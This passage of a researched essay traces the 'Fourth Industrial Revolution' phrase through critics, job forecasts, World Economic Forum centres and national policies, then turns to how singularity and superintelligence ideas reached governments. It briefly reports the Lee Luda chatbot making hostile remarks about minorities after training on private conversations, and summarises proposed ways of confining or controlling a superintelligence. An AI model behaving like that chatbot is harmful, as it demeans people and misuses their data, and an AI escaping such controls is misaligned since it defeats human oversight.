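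In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, an article with the same main title as Schwab's book, Moll satirises the formula as a recipe. A speaker lists seven to fifteen technologies that sound clever, declares that they are converging as never before, and predicts that they will transform every part of life. The speaker then cites the earlier industrial revolutions and names one or two core technologies for each. The recipe helps explain the phrase's reach, because a minister could follow it without technical knowledge and choose whichever technologies suited the country.

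For decades, commentators had predicted that computers would bring the industrial age to an end, so an industrial revolution was not the obvious comparison for them. *AI Can Be Analogous to Steam Power* (Simos, Konstantis and colleagues, 2022) examined about 100 articles published from the early 1960s to 2020 in three science magazines, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. Until the late 1980s, writers mostly associated intelligent machines with a "post-industrial" or "information" society, in which services and knowledge would matter more than making goods. By the 2010s, they were discussing an AI revolution that resembled the industrial ones.

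The questions changed along with the label. In the earlier period, some writers asked what political arrangements would let everyone benefit from automation. A 1963 article looked forward to a 15-hour working week but argued that automation could prosper only under socialism. A 1976 article asked whether Sweden should give workers a share of profits or move power from management to labour. Most of the later articles argued that new jobs would replace the old ones, as they had after the steam engine, and recommended retraining. A minority still asked who would hold power and receive the income, while "AI ethics" took over much of the attention that work had once received.

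Simos and colleagues see the industrial comparison as part of this more comfortable outlook, because it implies that the disruption will end well, as earlier disruption did. The comparison can also be alarming. Moll recalls the historian Eric Hobsbawm's judgement that Britain's industrial revolution raised productivity immensely but caused tragic human suffering.

About 100 articles chosen for their subject are not enough to show how common each view was. Simos and colleagues also call a 2015 article by Schwab one of the first uses of "fourth industrial revolution", although Slate's examples are up to 75 years older. The newspaper passages they quote compare AI with steam engines and tractors but do not mention a "fourth" revolution, so the analogy may have spread further in the press than the phrase.

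### Forty-seven percent

Forecasts of job losses gave the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" label much of its authority. The best known came from the Oxford economist Carl Frey and the Oxford machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, who concluded in 2013 that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk from automation. Morgan (2019), in *Will we work in twenty-first century capitalism?*, found that other researchers had cited their work 3,537 times by May 2019, and that McKinsey, Deloitte and Schwab had used it.

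Frey and Osborne began with 70 occupations from a US government database that describes the tasks in each job. They asked experts in AI and robotics whether machines would be able to do each occupation's main tasks, and recorded a yes or no. They then refined an algorithm until it reproduced the experts' answers, and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 employed 47 percent of American workers, and those below 0.3 employed 33 percent.

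The Bank of England applied the same method to the United Kingdom in 2015 and put 35 percent of jobs in the high-risk group. A year later, a study by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gave a lower figure for the United States of 9 percent, which was also the average for the 21 countries studied.

The gap arises mainly because Frey and Osborne counted whole occupations, whereas Arntz and colleagues counted tasks. Suppose a machine can do 70% of a typical bookkeeper's work, and the rest is talking to clients. Researchers who count occupations would class all bookkeepers as at high risk, while those who count tasks would class few as fully replaceable. Many bookkeepers may spend more time with clients instead, though their employers may also decide they need fewer of them.

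Morgan argues that neither number describes the future of work. Both leave out the jobs that technology creates and the effects of laws, customers' preferences and employers' decisions not to buy the machines. Running the algorithm repeatedly tests how well it agrees with the experts, not whether the experts were right. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that they were estimating what machines could do, not how many jobs would disappear, but a reader who sees only "47 percent" could easily miss this.

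Morgan goes too far in treating the two estimates as equally uninformative. The OECD study drops the assumption that everyone with the same job title does the same things, which most office workers could refute from experience. But the more careful estimate did not replace the more frightening one. A 2017 British government review of digital manufacturing listed both in a table of well-known findings.

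That review, *Made Smarter*, shows how the forecasts entered policy. Sixteen senior executives helped lead it, and Boston Consulting Group, which had also done research for the Forum, worked on its estimates. It predicted that, in the best case, new technology would displace 295,000 British jobs and create 470,000, a net gain of 175,000. Morgan objects that the review treated agreement with similar studies abroad as a sign of reliability, although the same few consultancies had produced many of those studies and the industry experts had been reading the same reports.

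According to Morgan, such numbers make people anxious and passive. They make a highly uncertain future seem settled, so the public hears that it must get used to the coming change, and individual workers become responsible for retraining. When the Bank's chief economist, Andy Haldane, presented the 35 percent figure to trade unionists in 2015, he offered three responses: relax, retrain or redistribute. Three years later its governor, Mark Carney, preferred an updated OECD estimate of around 10 percent and talked mainly about retraining. Morgan complains that neither man could point to a public forum where citizens could discuss what kind of economy they wanted.

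The claim about passivity describes these speeches and strategies fairly well, but the claim about anxiety is harder to support. Surveys in Britain and the United States found people worried about technological change, but Morgan does not compare people who had seen the forecasts with people who had not. People may have been worried already, and newspapers may have printed the forecasts because of that worry.

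### Moll's case against the revolution

Moll's first argument is that no fourth industrial revolution is taking place. *The Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2021), Moll's fullest statement of this argument, bases its criteria for an industrial revolution on the original one, which lasted from about 1760 to 1850. A later period qualifies only if it includes a technological revolution, a transformation of how people work, new relations between workers and employers, new forms of community, and a change in the world economy.

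The first Industrial Revolution clearly qualifies as a revolution. Steam engines and spinning machines moved work from cottages to factories and people from villages to cities. Factory owners came into conflict with a new working class. British mills used cotton that enslaved people had grown in America, and sold cloth to India, which had once supplied cloth to Britain. Moll also accepts a second revolution between 1865 and 1914 and a third, digital one from 1969, but sees present changes as a continuation of the third. For example, the proportion of mid-skill jobs in rich countries fell from 42 percent in 2000 to 32 percent, but automation had been eliminating such jobs since the 1980s.

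*Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a 'Fourth Industrial Revolution'* (2023) extends the argument to technology. Moll examines the history of the technologies that others cite as proof of the 4IR and finds that no technological revolution is under way either.

This is the weakest part of the case, because an old technology can have revolutionary effects once it works well enough. British mines had used steam engines for half a century before James Watt improved them. Moll also wrote before AI took over most of the coding at the leading AI laboratories. The social criteria still support Moll's case, since productivity and employment figures for 2026 show no upheaval on the scale of the factory system. But an official using such a demanding test can recognise a revolution only late in its course. In 1780, such an official would have found most of Britain working much as before.

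Marwala, then head of the University of Johannesburg, replied directly to Moll in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution has arrived* (2023). Marwala granted that the technologies had evolved from those of the third revolution but argued that their scale, scope and complexity amounted to a new one. The main evidence came from the COVID-19 pandemic, when universities moved their teaching online and health researchers used AI to find clusters of disease and check reports of vaccine side effects. Online teaching fits Moll's third revolution at least as well. Marwala also counted the phrase's dominance in business and politics as evidence of the revolution, but a phrase can become popular without being accurate.

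Marwala compared the 4IR to an "intelligence revolution" in which machines would eventually exceed human intelligence, which Marwala called the singularity. Marwala used this prospect to distinguish the fourth revolution from the third, whereas Schwab's case does not depend on it. Moll's *Scientific revolution, industrial revolution, technological revolution or revolutionary technology?* (2023) continued the dispute that March.

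Philbeck and Davis had offered a different defence two years before Moll's first article. They wrote that the 4IR is "not especially academic" and left it to historians to decide how to divide up the past. They saw the phrase as a tool that makes a set of changes easier to understand by naming them, and so prompts people to act together. They also described it as one of Jasanoff's sociotechnical imaginaries. This defence makes Moll's historical test largely irrelevant, since a tool can be useful even if it is poor history. But in making it, Philbeck and Davis also concede that the Forum was promoting a course of action, which raises the question of whose interests the tool serves.

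### Whose interests?

Second, Moll argues that the phrase serves the world's economic elites. The 2008 financial crisis had damaged confidence in free markets, and wages and secure jobs were under pressure in many countries. In Moll's view, people at the top of this system could defend it better by announcing a new era than by promising to repair the old one. The phrase also makes technology appear to cause social change, which draws attention away from political choices.

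The Forum's job forecasts are Moll's main example. In 2018 the Forum predicted that 75 million jobs would disappear and 133 million would appear, a net gain of 58 million. Moll contrasts this with figures from the International Labour Organization, which show more than 201 million people unemployed in 2017 and about two billion of the world's 3.3 billion workers in informal jobs by 2019. Those figures do not refute the forecast, because they do not isolate the effect of technology. Moll's better objection is that the Forum asked senior managers what they expected in their own companies, then presented the answers as the future of jobs in general.

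Morgan and Moll both worry about how the numbers affect people, but one thinks they frighten people and the other thinks they reassure them. Both could be right about different audiences. A worker who believes either forecast gets much the same advice, which is to learn new skills.

Elites may benefit from a phrase without having adopted it to hide something, and Schwab wrote openly that the owners of capital would gain most. Moll has a stronger case about remedies, because better schools, flexible regulation and cooperation with companies would not change who owns the machines. Philbeck and Davis did propose that technology should empower citizens and that governments, industries and interest groups should share the important decisions. But they were officials of an organisation that depends on large companies for its funds, so they were not well placed to judge whether it met these aims.

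### The centres and the Intelligent Age

The Forum also built a permanent organisation around the phrase. It opened its first Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco in 2017, then recruited partners to run centres elsewhere. The Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026) lists 24 centres in 18 countries. Many of the hosts are public bodies, including Azerbaijan's economy ministry, Qatar's finance ministry and Serbia's office for digital government.

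Meanwhile the Forum has moved on to another name, the "Intelligent Age". Its theme for Davos in January 2025 was "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age", and that October the Malaysian centre helped it hold a "Powering the Intelligent Age Summit" in Kuala Lumpur. In January 2026 the network added two centres in Abu Dhabi and one each in London, Paris and Andhra Pradesh, none of which has "Fourth Industrial Revolution" in its name. Three of the five specialise in AI, one in quantum technology, robotics and space, and one in energy and cybersecurity.

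The older label has been fading from the names of new centres for several years, as a count of the 24 shows.

| Year of launch | Centres | With "Fourth Industrial Revolution" in the name |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2023 | 9 | 9 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 |
| 2025 | 3 | 1 |
| 2026 | 5 | 0 |

The count leaves out centres that are no longer in the network. Part of the change may also reflect specialisation, since a centre devoted to space has good reason to put "space" in its name. But the centre in Telangana, India, still took the older label, although it has specialised in the life sciences since it opened in 2023.

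Much of the centres' work is training, digital government and help for industry. In Azerbaijan, 52,500 people enrolled in online courses and completed 86,000 of the 243,000 they started. The Medellín centre secured 10,000 training places from Google and reports that 2,138 people have completed the training. A centre in Ukraine catalogued more than 250 digital government projects. Saudi Arabia's centre produced a national framework for quantum technology, and Rwanda's centre hosted a summit where an African declaration on AI was announced.

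The Forum compiled all these figures from the centres' own reports. It lists $25 billion of investment and 500,000 jobs as results of a life-sciences policy in Telangana, but both are targets. Its figure of up to 19,000 new jobs from an industrial programme in Malaysia is a projection to 2040. A training scheme in Telangana gives its placement rate as 72 percent, but it reports 105 internships and job offers for 140 students, which would be 75 percent.

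The most substantial case comes from Serbia, where the centre coordinated a law and a computer system for sending sick-leave records directly between doctors, employers and the state health insurer. Patients no longer have to carry the papers, and the Forum estimates that employers save between $7.5 million and $18 million a year. The centre may well have sped up the reform by getting several public bodies to work together. But replacing paper forms with a database belongs to the computer revolution, and Serbia had good reasons to do it regardless of what the Forum called the era.

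## What governments built under the Fourth Industrial Revolution label

### South Korea adopts the phrase

In February 2017, before President Moon took office, South Korea's government convened a Fourth Industrial Revolution Strategy Committee of 29 ministers and outside members, according to the news blog koreafntimes (2017). The deputy prime minister chaired it, and it was to meet every quarter. Moon came from the opposing party but kept the phrase and gave his own committee a higher rank.

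The phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" reached South Korea from Davos in January 2016. That March AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. Most Koreans had expected Lee to win. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *South Korea's Science and Technology* (2024), the defeat prompted the media to mention the Fourth Industrial Revolution more often, and the candidates in the 2017 presidential election included it in their pledges.

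The match also makes it hard to attribute what followed to the phrase alone. The journal *Nature* reported that within days of the match, the government had promised about 1 trillion won (some $860 million) for AI by 2020. Lee's loss might have prompted the same promise even if ministers had never heard of Schwab.

Schwab's phrase provided a general account of what was wrong with the economy, which a Go match could not. In a November 2017 plan, Moon's ministries described a country with chronic low growth and worsening social problems, and presented the new revolution as a way to solve both. They wrote that South Korea had industrialised late but had done well out of information technology, and could do so again.

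Government research institutes reported that large companies made up 0.1 percent of South Korea's firms but accounted for 52.4 percent of production. About 30 people a year earned doctorates in AI, compared with more than 2,000 in China. The institutes also cited a ranking by the Swiss bank UBS that placed South Korea 25th in the world for readiness for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, but 83rd for labour market flexibility and 62nd for legal protections. They warned that existing laws would hold back new industries. These findings suggested a need for training, research and looser regulation, and the government's plan included all three.

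### From robots to data

The plan was called I-Korea 4.0. According to the OECD's *Plan to Respond to the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Innovative Growth* (2025), the science ministry and the presidential committee shared responsibility for it, and it had an estimated budget of around €1 billion a year.

The committee's job was to deliberate on national strategy and coordinate the ministries. In 2018 it chose healthcare and robotics as the main sources of future growth, as Seo reported in *Korea finds healthcare and robot industry as main drivers*, and planned to give 1,000 robots to elderly and disabled people by the end of that year.

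By 2020 the committee was concentrating on AI. It began its third term that March with more AI specialists and a new task, overseeing how ministries carried out the national AI strategy, as Bu reported in *4th Industrial Revolution Committee 3rd Term Launches*. It then had 20 members from outside government and six officials. A year later the prime minister joined as co-chair and the committee took charge of national data policy, calling itself a "data control tower", according to Koo's *Launch of the 4th Industrial Revolution Committee 4th Term*. It still had 20 outside members but now had 14 officials. The committee had started with private experts advising the state, and it was becoming a place where ministries negotiated with one another.

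Spending also grew. In a speech that opens the Government of the Republic of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Moon said the next year's budget included 1.7 trillion won for data, networks and AI, 50 percent more than the year before. A wider total, which added semiconductors, health technology and future vehicles, rose from 3.2 trillion to 4.7 trillion won. The state had supported chips and cars for decades, so the wider total is little evidence that the phrase influenced spending. The increase for data, networks and AI is better evidence that the committee's choice of priorities mattered, though AI budgets were rising in many countries at the time.

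In the strategy, officials also adapted Schwab's history to AI. They wrote that machines replaced physical labour in the first industrial revolution and that AI would replace intellectual labour in the fourth. They cited a McKinsey forecast that South Korea would lose 7 million jobs and gain 7.3 million.

### Results and a disputed record

Moon promised a system of "approve first, regulate later", under which companies could try anything the law did not forbid. The main legal change was a revision of three data laws. It let companies use personal data for research and statistics without further permission once they had replaced names and other identifying details with codes. Critics warned that someone could still identify the people in the data.

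The Japan Science and Technology Agency credits the revision with the data industry's growth from 13.8 trillion won in 2016 to 20 trillion in 2020. But most of that growth must have come before the new laws, since Moon was still asking the National Assembly to pass the bills in October 2019.

Other results are easier to connect to public policy. South Korea's government raised tax credits for building 5G mobile networks from 2–3 percent to about 6 percent, and the country became the first to offer 5G on smartphones, although users complained of frequent faults. The government also spent about 50 billion won over three years on Dr. Answer, a medical AI system. It says the system's colonoscopy software raised accuracy from 74 to 92 percent.

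Deregulation went less far than Moon had promised. The government created "regulatory sandboxes", in which a company can test a product under relaxed rules, but many firms found them hard to enter. Lee Luda, a chatbot that a private company launched in December 2020, showed what could go wrong without clear rules. It made hostile remarks about sexual minorities and disabled people, and the company had trained it on users' private conversations. The company withdrew it after a month.

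### Closing the committee

President Yoon Suk-yeol's government announced in July 2022 that it would abolish the committee as part of a much larger cut in the number of committees. The science ministry reviewed 29 committees related to its work. Of the three that reported directly to the president, only the space committee would continue to do so. The ministry gave administrative reasons and did not argue that the Fourth Industrial Revolution was over or had never begun. Kim reported a vice minister's explanation that people had complained of too many committees, so officials were asking how often each one met, whether it was still needed and whether it could merge with another.

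Shin Yun-sik, a former telecoms executive, objected in *Expand — not dismantle — the committee*. Shin agreed that the committee had failed, but blamed its weakness. Moon had let somebody else chair it, and without the president it had become an advisory arm of the science ministry. Shin wanted the president to chair it, the prime minister and an expert to be deputies, and the committee to have the powers of a government agency. Shin thought chip-industry training showed the need for this, because the education ministry, working alone, had hurriedly drawn up a plan to train 150,000 workers when several ministries should have been involved.

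Shin argued that Moon's committee had done badly, citing a ranking by the business school IMD that placed South Korea 49th of 64 countries for regulation and labour-market flexibility. The Japanese agency, which views the same years favourably, cites a ranking of governments' readiness for AI in which South Korea rose from 26th to 7th in one year. Both rankings may be accurate, since a country can become very good at digital government without changing its employment law. Neither ranking measures the committee's work separately.

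### A new committee for AI

Shin's main proposal came true under another name. In September 2024 Yoon launched a National AI Committee and chaired it himself. A year later the next president, Lee Jae Myung, replaced it with a National AI Strategy Committee with wider powers, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea launches reorganized AI committee to speed up sector's development*. At its launch, the new committee approved plans to finish a national action plan, find a private partner for a national AI computing centre and complete the detailed rules under a new AI law.

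The renamed committee kept much of the old one's work. Like its predecessor, it coordinates ministries, brings in private partners and promotes AI as a source of growth. In May 2026 it was reviewing each ministry's progress every quarter and checking proposed AI projects for overlap before the 2027 budget, according to DigitalToday. Its deputy chair, the science minister, promised to keep it working as an "AI control tower", a phrase that echoes the "data control tower" of 2021. Shin had accused the science ministry of reducing the earlier committee to an adviser.

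The biggest difference is that South Korea now has a law on AI. The AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026, provides for a national AI committee and an AI safety institute, according to the OECD. It also requires companies that offer high-risk or generative AI to meet transparency, safety and accountability duties. Moon's committee had mostly looked for rules to relax. The law still supports industry, but it also gives officials rules to enforce. It came after chatbots had made AI's risks familiar to most voters.

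### Denmark and the inevitable future

Denmark was already one of the five most digitised countries in the world when its leaders took up the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" (4IR), so they were not trying to catch up. Daily Maverick's *Fourth Industrial Revolution*, by Jeremy Baskin and Kasper Schiølin, compares Denmark with South Africa and describes what the Danish leaders built. Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen created a Disruption Council in response to Davos and led it himself. Rob Nail of Singularity University, a training company that Kurzweil had co-founded, flew in to advise him. An opposition member of parliament, whom the World Economic Forum had chosen as a Young Global Leader, launched a separate SIRI Commission to prepare the country for the 4IR. Most of its members came from private companies. Denmark also opened the world's first "tech embassy", in Palo Alto, California.

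These bodies gave advice and made contacts. Denmark's Disruption Council finished in 2019 with a report on education, companies, the labour market and trade. Danish governments already consulted employers and unions on these subjects.

Schiølin, then a research fellow at Harvard, published a fuller study of the Danish case in 2020. It examines the Forum's publications and how people in Denmark received them, and identifies three strategies that turned a corporate vision into national policy.

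One technique is to alternate pessimism with optimism. An audience hears that the revolution could destroy jobs and leave whole countries behind, then that those who adapt will prosper, so adapting looks like the only sensible response. Another, which Schiølin calls "epochalism", is to announce that a new epoch has begun. If everything is about to change, past experience seems a poor guide, and a union official who remembers earlier waves of automation has less standing in the discussion. The third is to present the change as inevitable, so that people can discuss how to prepare for it but not whether they want it.

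Schiølin calls the result "future essentialism", the belief that the future already has a fixed character. On this view, experts can discover what the future will be like and governments can prepare for it, but voters cannot choose a different one. This is more specific than optimism about technology, since a minister may be optimistic about robots and still think that parliament should decide where companies use them.

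Reading texts can explain why a message was persuasive, but not what Rasmussen would have done without it. Denmark had digitised its public services long before 2016. The message also lost influence fairly soon. *The Need for Speed* (2021), a study of Danish digital policy papers from 2015 to 2020, found that the language of inevitability was prominent until mid-2018. After that, officials wrote more about non-economic values and aimed to influence technological development rather than adapt to it. This change began under Rasmussen, who remained prime minister until June 2019.

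### South Africa's commission

South Africa's approach was almost identical to Denmark's, according to Baskin and Schiølin, although South Africa had about ten times the population and roughly the same total income. The governing party, the African National Congress, resolved in 2017 to take part in the shift to the 4IR. President Cyril Ramaphosa then set up and chaired a 30-person commission, and the government agreed to fund a centre in Pretoria with the Forum.

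Baskin and Schiølin think international rankings encouraged this sameness. The consulting firm A.T. Kearney had produced an index for the Forum that measured countries' readiness for the future of production. It relied heavily on surveys of executives, and the policies it rewarded included flexible rules on hiring and firing. Denmark scored 7.20 on one of its main measures and was a "leading" country, while South Africa scored 5.02 and fell into the lowest group, "nascent". A government that wants to rise in the index has to please the executives who answer the survey. The argument is plausible, though Baskin and Schiølin name no South African decision that followed from the index.

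Ramaphosa's deputy on the commission was Marwala, who later defended the revolution's existence against Moll. Its report, which the government published in October 2020, made eight recommendations. The commission wanted the state to:

- invest in people's skills;
- set up an AI institute;
- create a platform for advanced manufacturing and new materials;
- secure data and make it available for innovation;
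- offer incentives to future industries;
- build the necessary infrastructure;
- review laws and policies;
- create a council in the president's office to coordinate the work.

Only the AI institute was specific to AI. It opened in November 2022 as a partnership between the communications department and two universities.

Local critics objected to the whole approach. Moll considered the phrase a myth that served elites. Baskin and Schiølin, writing before the commission reported, argued that a developing country needs "appropriate technologies and appropriate ideas" of its own, and complained that the public's future was being decided from above. The commission's recommendations partly support their criticism, because a list of skills, data, incentives and infrastructure would suit almost any country. But South Africa did lack skilled workers and affordable internet access, and a government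 could reasonably want to improve both, whatever its view of the World Economic Forum.

The communications department later published a separate AI policy document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework*, in August 2024. It still covers skills and infrastructure, but it also covers privacy, bias, safety and human control of AI systems. As in South Korea, officials paid more attention to the risks of AI once they were writing specifically about AI.

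### Britain's white paper

The British government used the phrase mainly to argue for changing how regulators work. Greg Clark, the business secretary, presented *Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* to Parliament in June 2019. His foreword linked each of the first three industrial revolutions to a British inventor: Thomas Savery for steam, Michael Faraday for electricity and Tim Berners-Lee for the web.

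The government saw the problem as technology changing faster than rules. In a survey it cited, only 29 percent of businesses thought its approach to regulation helped them bring new products to market efficiently, and 92 percent expected harm within two or three years if regulators failed to keep up. Businesses have an obvious interest in saying so, and the government did not compare their answers with a similar survey of consumers or workers.

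The UK's 2019 white paper "Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution" promised a Regulatory Horizons Council of independent experts to spot new technologies and advise on which rules to change. The government would also pilot an "innovation test" requiring officials to consider how a law they were drafting would affect new products. It would prefer laws that set a required outcome and let companies decide how to reach it.

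Some of this work predated the white paper. The financial regulator had opened its sandbox in 2016, and more than 20 countries had copied it. A Regulators' Pioneer Fund had begun in 2018 with £10 million for 15 projects, including trials of self-steering ships and AI legal services. The white paper brought such schemes together and added new ones. The government also formed a partnership with the Forum.

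The institutions have outlasted the label. The Regulatory Horizons Council became part of a newer body, the Regulatory Innovation Office, in October 2025. That office awarded £8.9 million through the Pioneer Fund in its first year, according to its report *One Year On* (2025). The UK government's *The Regulatory Horizons Council Charter* (2026) still describes the council's purpose as supporting the "rapid and safe introduction" of innovations, the same words as in 2019, but no longer uses the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution". Ministers set the council's work programme every year and must normally publish a response to its advice within three months, though they can reject the advice.

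### China, the BRICS and the new industrial revolution

Chinese leaders use a related expression that draws less on Schwab. In 2013, Xi Jinping was already speaking of a new round of scientific and technological revolution and industrial transformation. When China hosted the G20 group of large economies in 2016, the group's leaders endorsed a New Industrial Revolution Action Plan. Calling the revolution "new" avoids the question of whether it is the third or the fourth.

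China carried the expression into its AI policy. Its national AI plan of July 2017 calls AI the driving force for "a new round of industrial transformation". The plan aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, and gave the science ministry a leading role in carrying it out.

The BRICS group, then made up of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, used both versions. The theme of its July 2018 summit in Johannesburg included "the 4th Industrial Revolution". The leaders agreed there to create a Partnership on New Industrial Revolution to encourage cooperation on digital technology, industry and investment, link science parks and support small technology companies. China opened an innovation centre for the partnership in Xiamen in 2020. Governments that distrusted one another on security could cooperate on an industrial revolution fairly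 easily, since each could contribute its own factories and training schemes.

### What the AI strategies kept

Many governments published separate AI strategies from 2017 onwards, some while their Fourth Industrial Revolution committees were still meeting. For *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) read 14 official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany to find out how governments justify these strategies. They noted the themes in each document, grouped those that appeared in all four countries, and then examined how the themes fitted together into a story.

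Governments everywhere told much the same story. AI was either a historic break or the latest in a line of great transformations, and it was coming regardless. Other countries were racing to master it, so a nation that hesitated would lose its prosperity or its security. But the outcome was still uncertain, so the country needed its leaders to act. President Emmanuel Macron of France said the revolution was happening now and not in 50 or 60 years. German officials warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow".

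Bareis and Katzenbach point out that if nobody can stop AI, it is hard to see what leaders are supposed to decide. This inconsistency is politically useful, because people are less likely to ask whether to adopt AI at all if they think it is inevitable, while uncertainty gives ministers a reason to announce a programme.

These documents plainly use two of Schiølin's three strategies, the new epoch and inevitability, and their mixture of hopes and fears resembles the other. They mostly no longer call the revolution the fourth. The similarities do not make Schwab the source, because politicians had described technology as an unstoppable revolution for well over a century. Donald Trump's talk in 2018 of "new technological revolutions" sounds more like an American tradition than like the language of Davos.

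The four countries wanted quite different things from AI:

| Country | What AI is for |
|---|---|
| Germany | Stronger manufacturing, within a framework of individual rights |
| France | Human progress in health, transport and the environment |
| United States | Jobs and growth through free enterprise, and military strength |
| China | Higher living standards, and close monitoring to keep social order |

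Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such visions can lock a country into one path, since governments back them with money and leaders lose face if they change course. The documents they studied are too recent to test this, but Denmark's change of tone in 2018 suggests that at least the rhetoric can shift quickly. National visions are also less uniform than official papers imply. For *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng interviewed people from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society in the United States, China and Germany, and found competing ideas of AI's future within each country.

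### Growth, skills and lighter rules

South Korea, Denmark, South Africa and Britain each put the head of government or an economic, science or communications minister in charge of policy on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, rather than a defence or security minister. Their plans repeatedly offered training, investment and rules that would obstruct new products less often. *Repudiating the Fourth Industrial Revolution Discourse*, an analysis of national and intergovernmental strategies, found that these also leaned towards business and gave more attention to whether companies could adapt than to whether society could.

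The phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" never caught on in the United States, as Governing's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Struggle for a Preferred Future* observes. American officials still promised in 2018 to remove barriers to AI innovation and help workers and industry benefit from it, so a government could arrive at lighter regulation and support for business without adopting Schwab's phrase. The clearest difference from countries that used the phrase is that the US Defense Department wrote its own AI strategy and warned that falling behind would endanger the country. That difference may have more to do with America's military role than with the language its officials used.

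China only partly fits the pattern. Its science ministry had a leading role and its plan sought growth, but officials who talked of industrial transformation also planned for surveillance. The plan recommended using AI to predict threats to public order and to track changes in how groups of people think.

Britain's white paper also combined plans to deregulate with support for new regulation. In it, the government restated its commitment to new laws against online abuse and described its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was to advise on how to strengthen the rules for AI.

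The clearest exception comes from South Korea itself, where the health ministry cited the Fourth Industrial Revolution when it set up a council of officials and outside experts on the ethics of genomics and AI, according to Korea Biomedical Review. A ministry official said new life-science technology was forcing the government to revise its regulations and discuss the ethical issues. The science ministry had drawn the opposite lesson from the same phrase, and each ministry seems to have taken it as a reason to do more of what it already did.

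## How superintelligence reached governments and the singularity did not

South Korea, Denmark and South Africa set up Fourth Industrial Revolution bodies within a few years of Schwab's book. No country set up a national committee on the singularity in the thirty years between Vinge's 1993 paper and the end of 2023. Bostrom's book on superintelligence appeared in 2014. American officials considered the danger in 2016 and set it aside, and heads of government took it up only in 2023.

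### The singularity's friends

The singularity had rich and well-connected supporters. In 2006 Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute, a small charity that studied self-improving AI, held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University. It became an annual conference. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, about 25 speakers spent two days discussing subjects from AI and robotics to regenerative medicine.

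Singularity University opened in 2009 at a NASA research park in California. Scientific American's *Singularity University* reported that the school hoped to enroll 120 students in a summer. By the end of 2012 it had taught students and business leaders from more than 70 countries, and its partners included Google, Nokia and General Electric, according to a Singularity University press release (2012).

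The university issued that release because it had just bought the Summit and the Singularity Institute's brand. The sale transferred the name from the people most worried about an intelligence explosion to an organisation that also taught energy, design and entrepreneurship. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, explained that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since the institute's founding in 2000, and promised a new name to prevent confusion. The institute soon became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

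Singularity University's chief executive, Rob Nail, later advised the Danish prime minister, but Denmark used his advice in its preparations for the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

AI researchers were sceptical of the singularity. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of leading researchers to discuss the long-term future of AI. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on safety guidelines for genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. One group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention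 to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The other groups discussed privacy, criminal uses of AI and liability for machines' mistakes.

The chairs had chosen Asilomar partly for its symbolism, but they played down the comparison with the biologists' meeting there in 1975. The biologists had just learned to alter genes and had suspended some experiments, while AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and the chairs cited a book and a forthcoming film, both called *The Singularity Is Near*. The panel did want more research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", but these requests gave governments little to do.

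A defender of the singularity, whose reply appeared with a reprint of Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), argued that talk about the singularity was only partly about avoiding disaster. In the commentator's view, nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" for help, because more and more people would join the effort, "mostly for happy reasons".

### A date without a remedy

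In 2016, Eden tried more directly to interest governments in the singularity, with a self-funded report for policymakers. Eden wrote that a singularity might occur around 2045 and warned against a "policy vacuum". Eden found that every careful account of the singularity included superintelligence, accelerating progress and a break in history. The break resembles the edge of a black hole, since nobody outside can see past it.

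The report reviewed several ways to control a superintelligence, such as building in human values, confining the machine, or letting it answer only yes or no. Eden considered the yes-or-no machine promising, but doubted that anyone could enforce a control method worldwide when armies and companies would gain by loosening it. A ban would drive research underground. The report praised the biologists' moratorium and guidelines as effective, but did not propose an equivalent for AI. Its central recommendation was a reasoned and well-informed debate. It gave officials a date and several reasons to worry, but recommended no legislation and named no agency to take charge.

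In Kingdon's terms, the singularity presented a problem but no policy proposal. The problem was also distant, since a politician who took office in 2016 would face six or seven elections before the predicted date of 2045.

The singularity's religious overtones made it harder to take seriously, but they cannot be the main reason governments ignored it, because governments took up superintelligence despite similar criticism. Critics had called the singularity "the rapture of the nerds", a comparison that Kurzweil's hope of overcoming ageing invites, and Eden spent much of the report arguing that the debate was legitimate. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* likewise compares the early theory of superintelligence to medieval theology and calls its promoters prophets.

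The lack of a responsible agency matters more. Ministries could divide the Fourth Industrial Revolution among themselves, but not the singularity.

The contrast between the singularity and superintelligence is somewhat less sharp than it looks, however. MIRI continued to work on Good's argument under its new name after 2013. Part of what governments heard about superintelligence ten years later was the old singularity argument, now without a predicted date and with a research programme to support it.

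### From a book to a research programme

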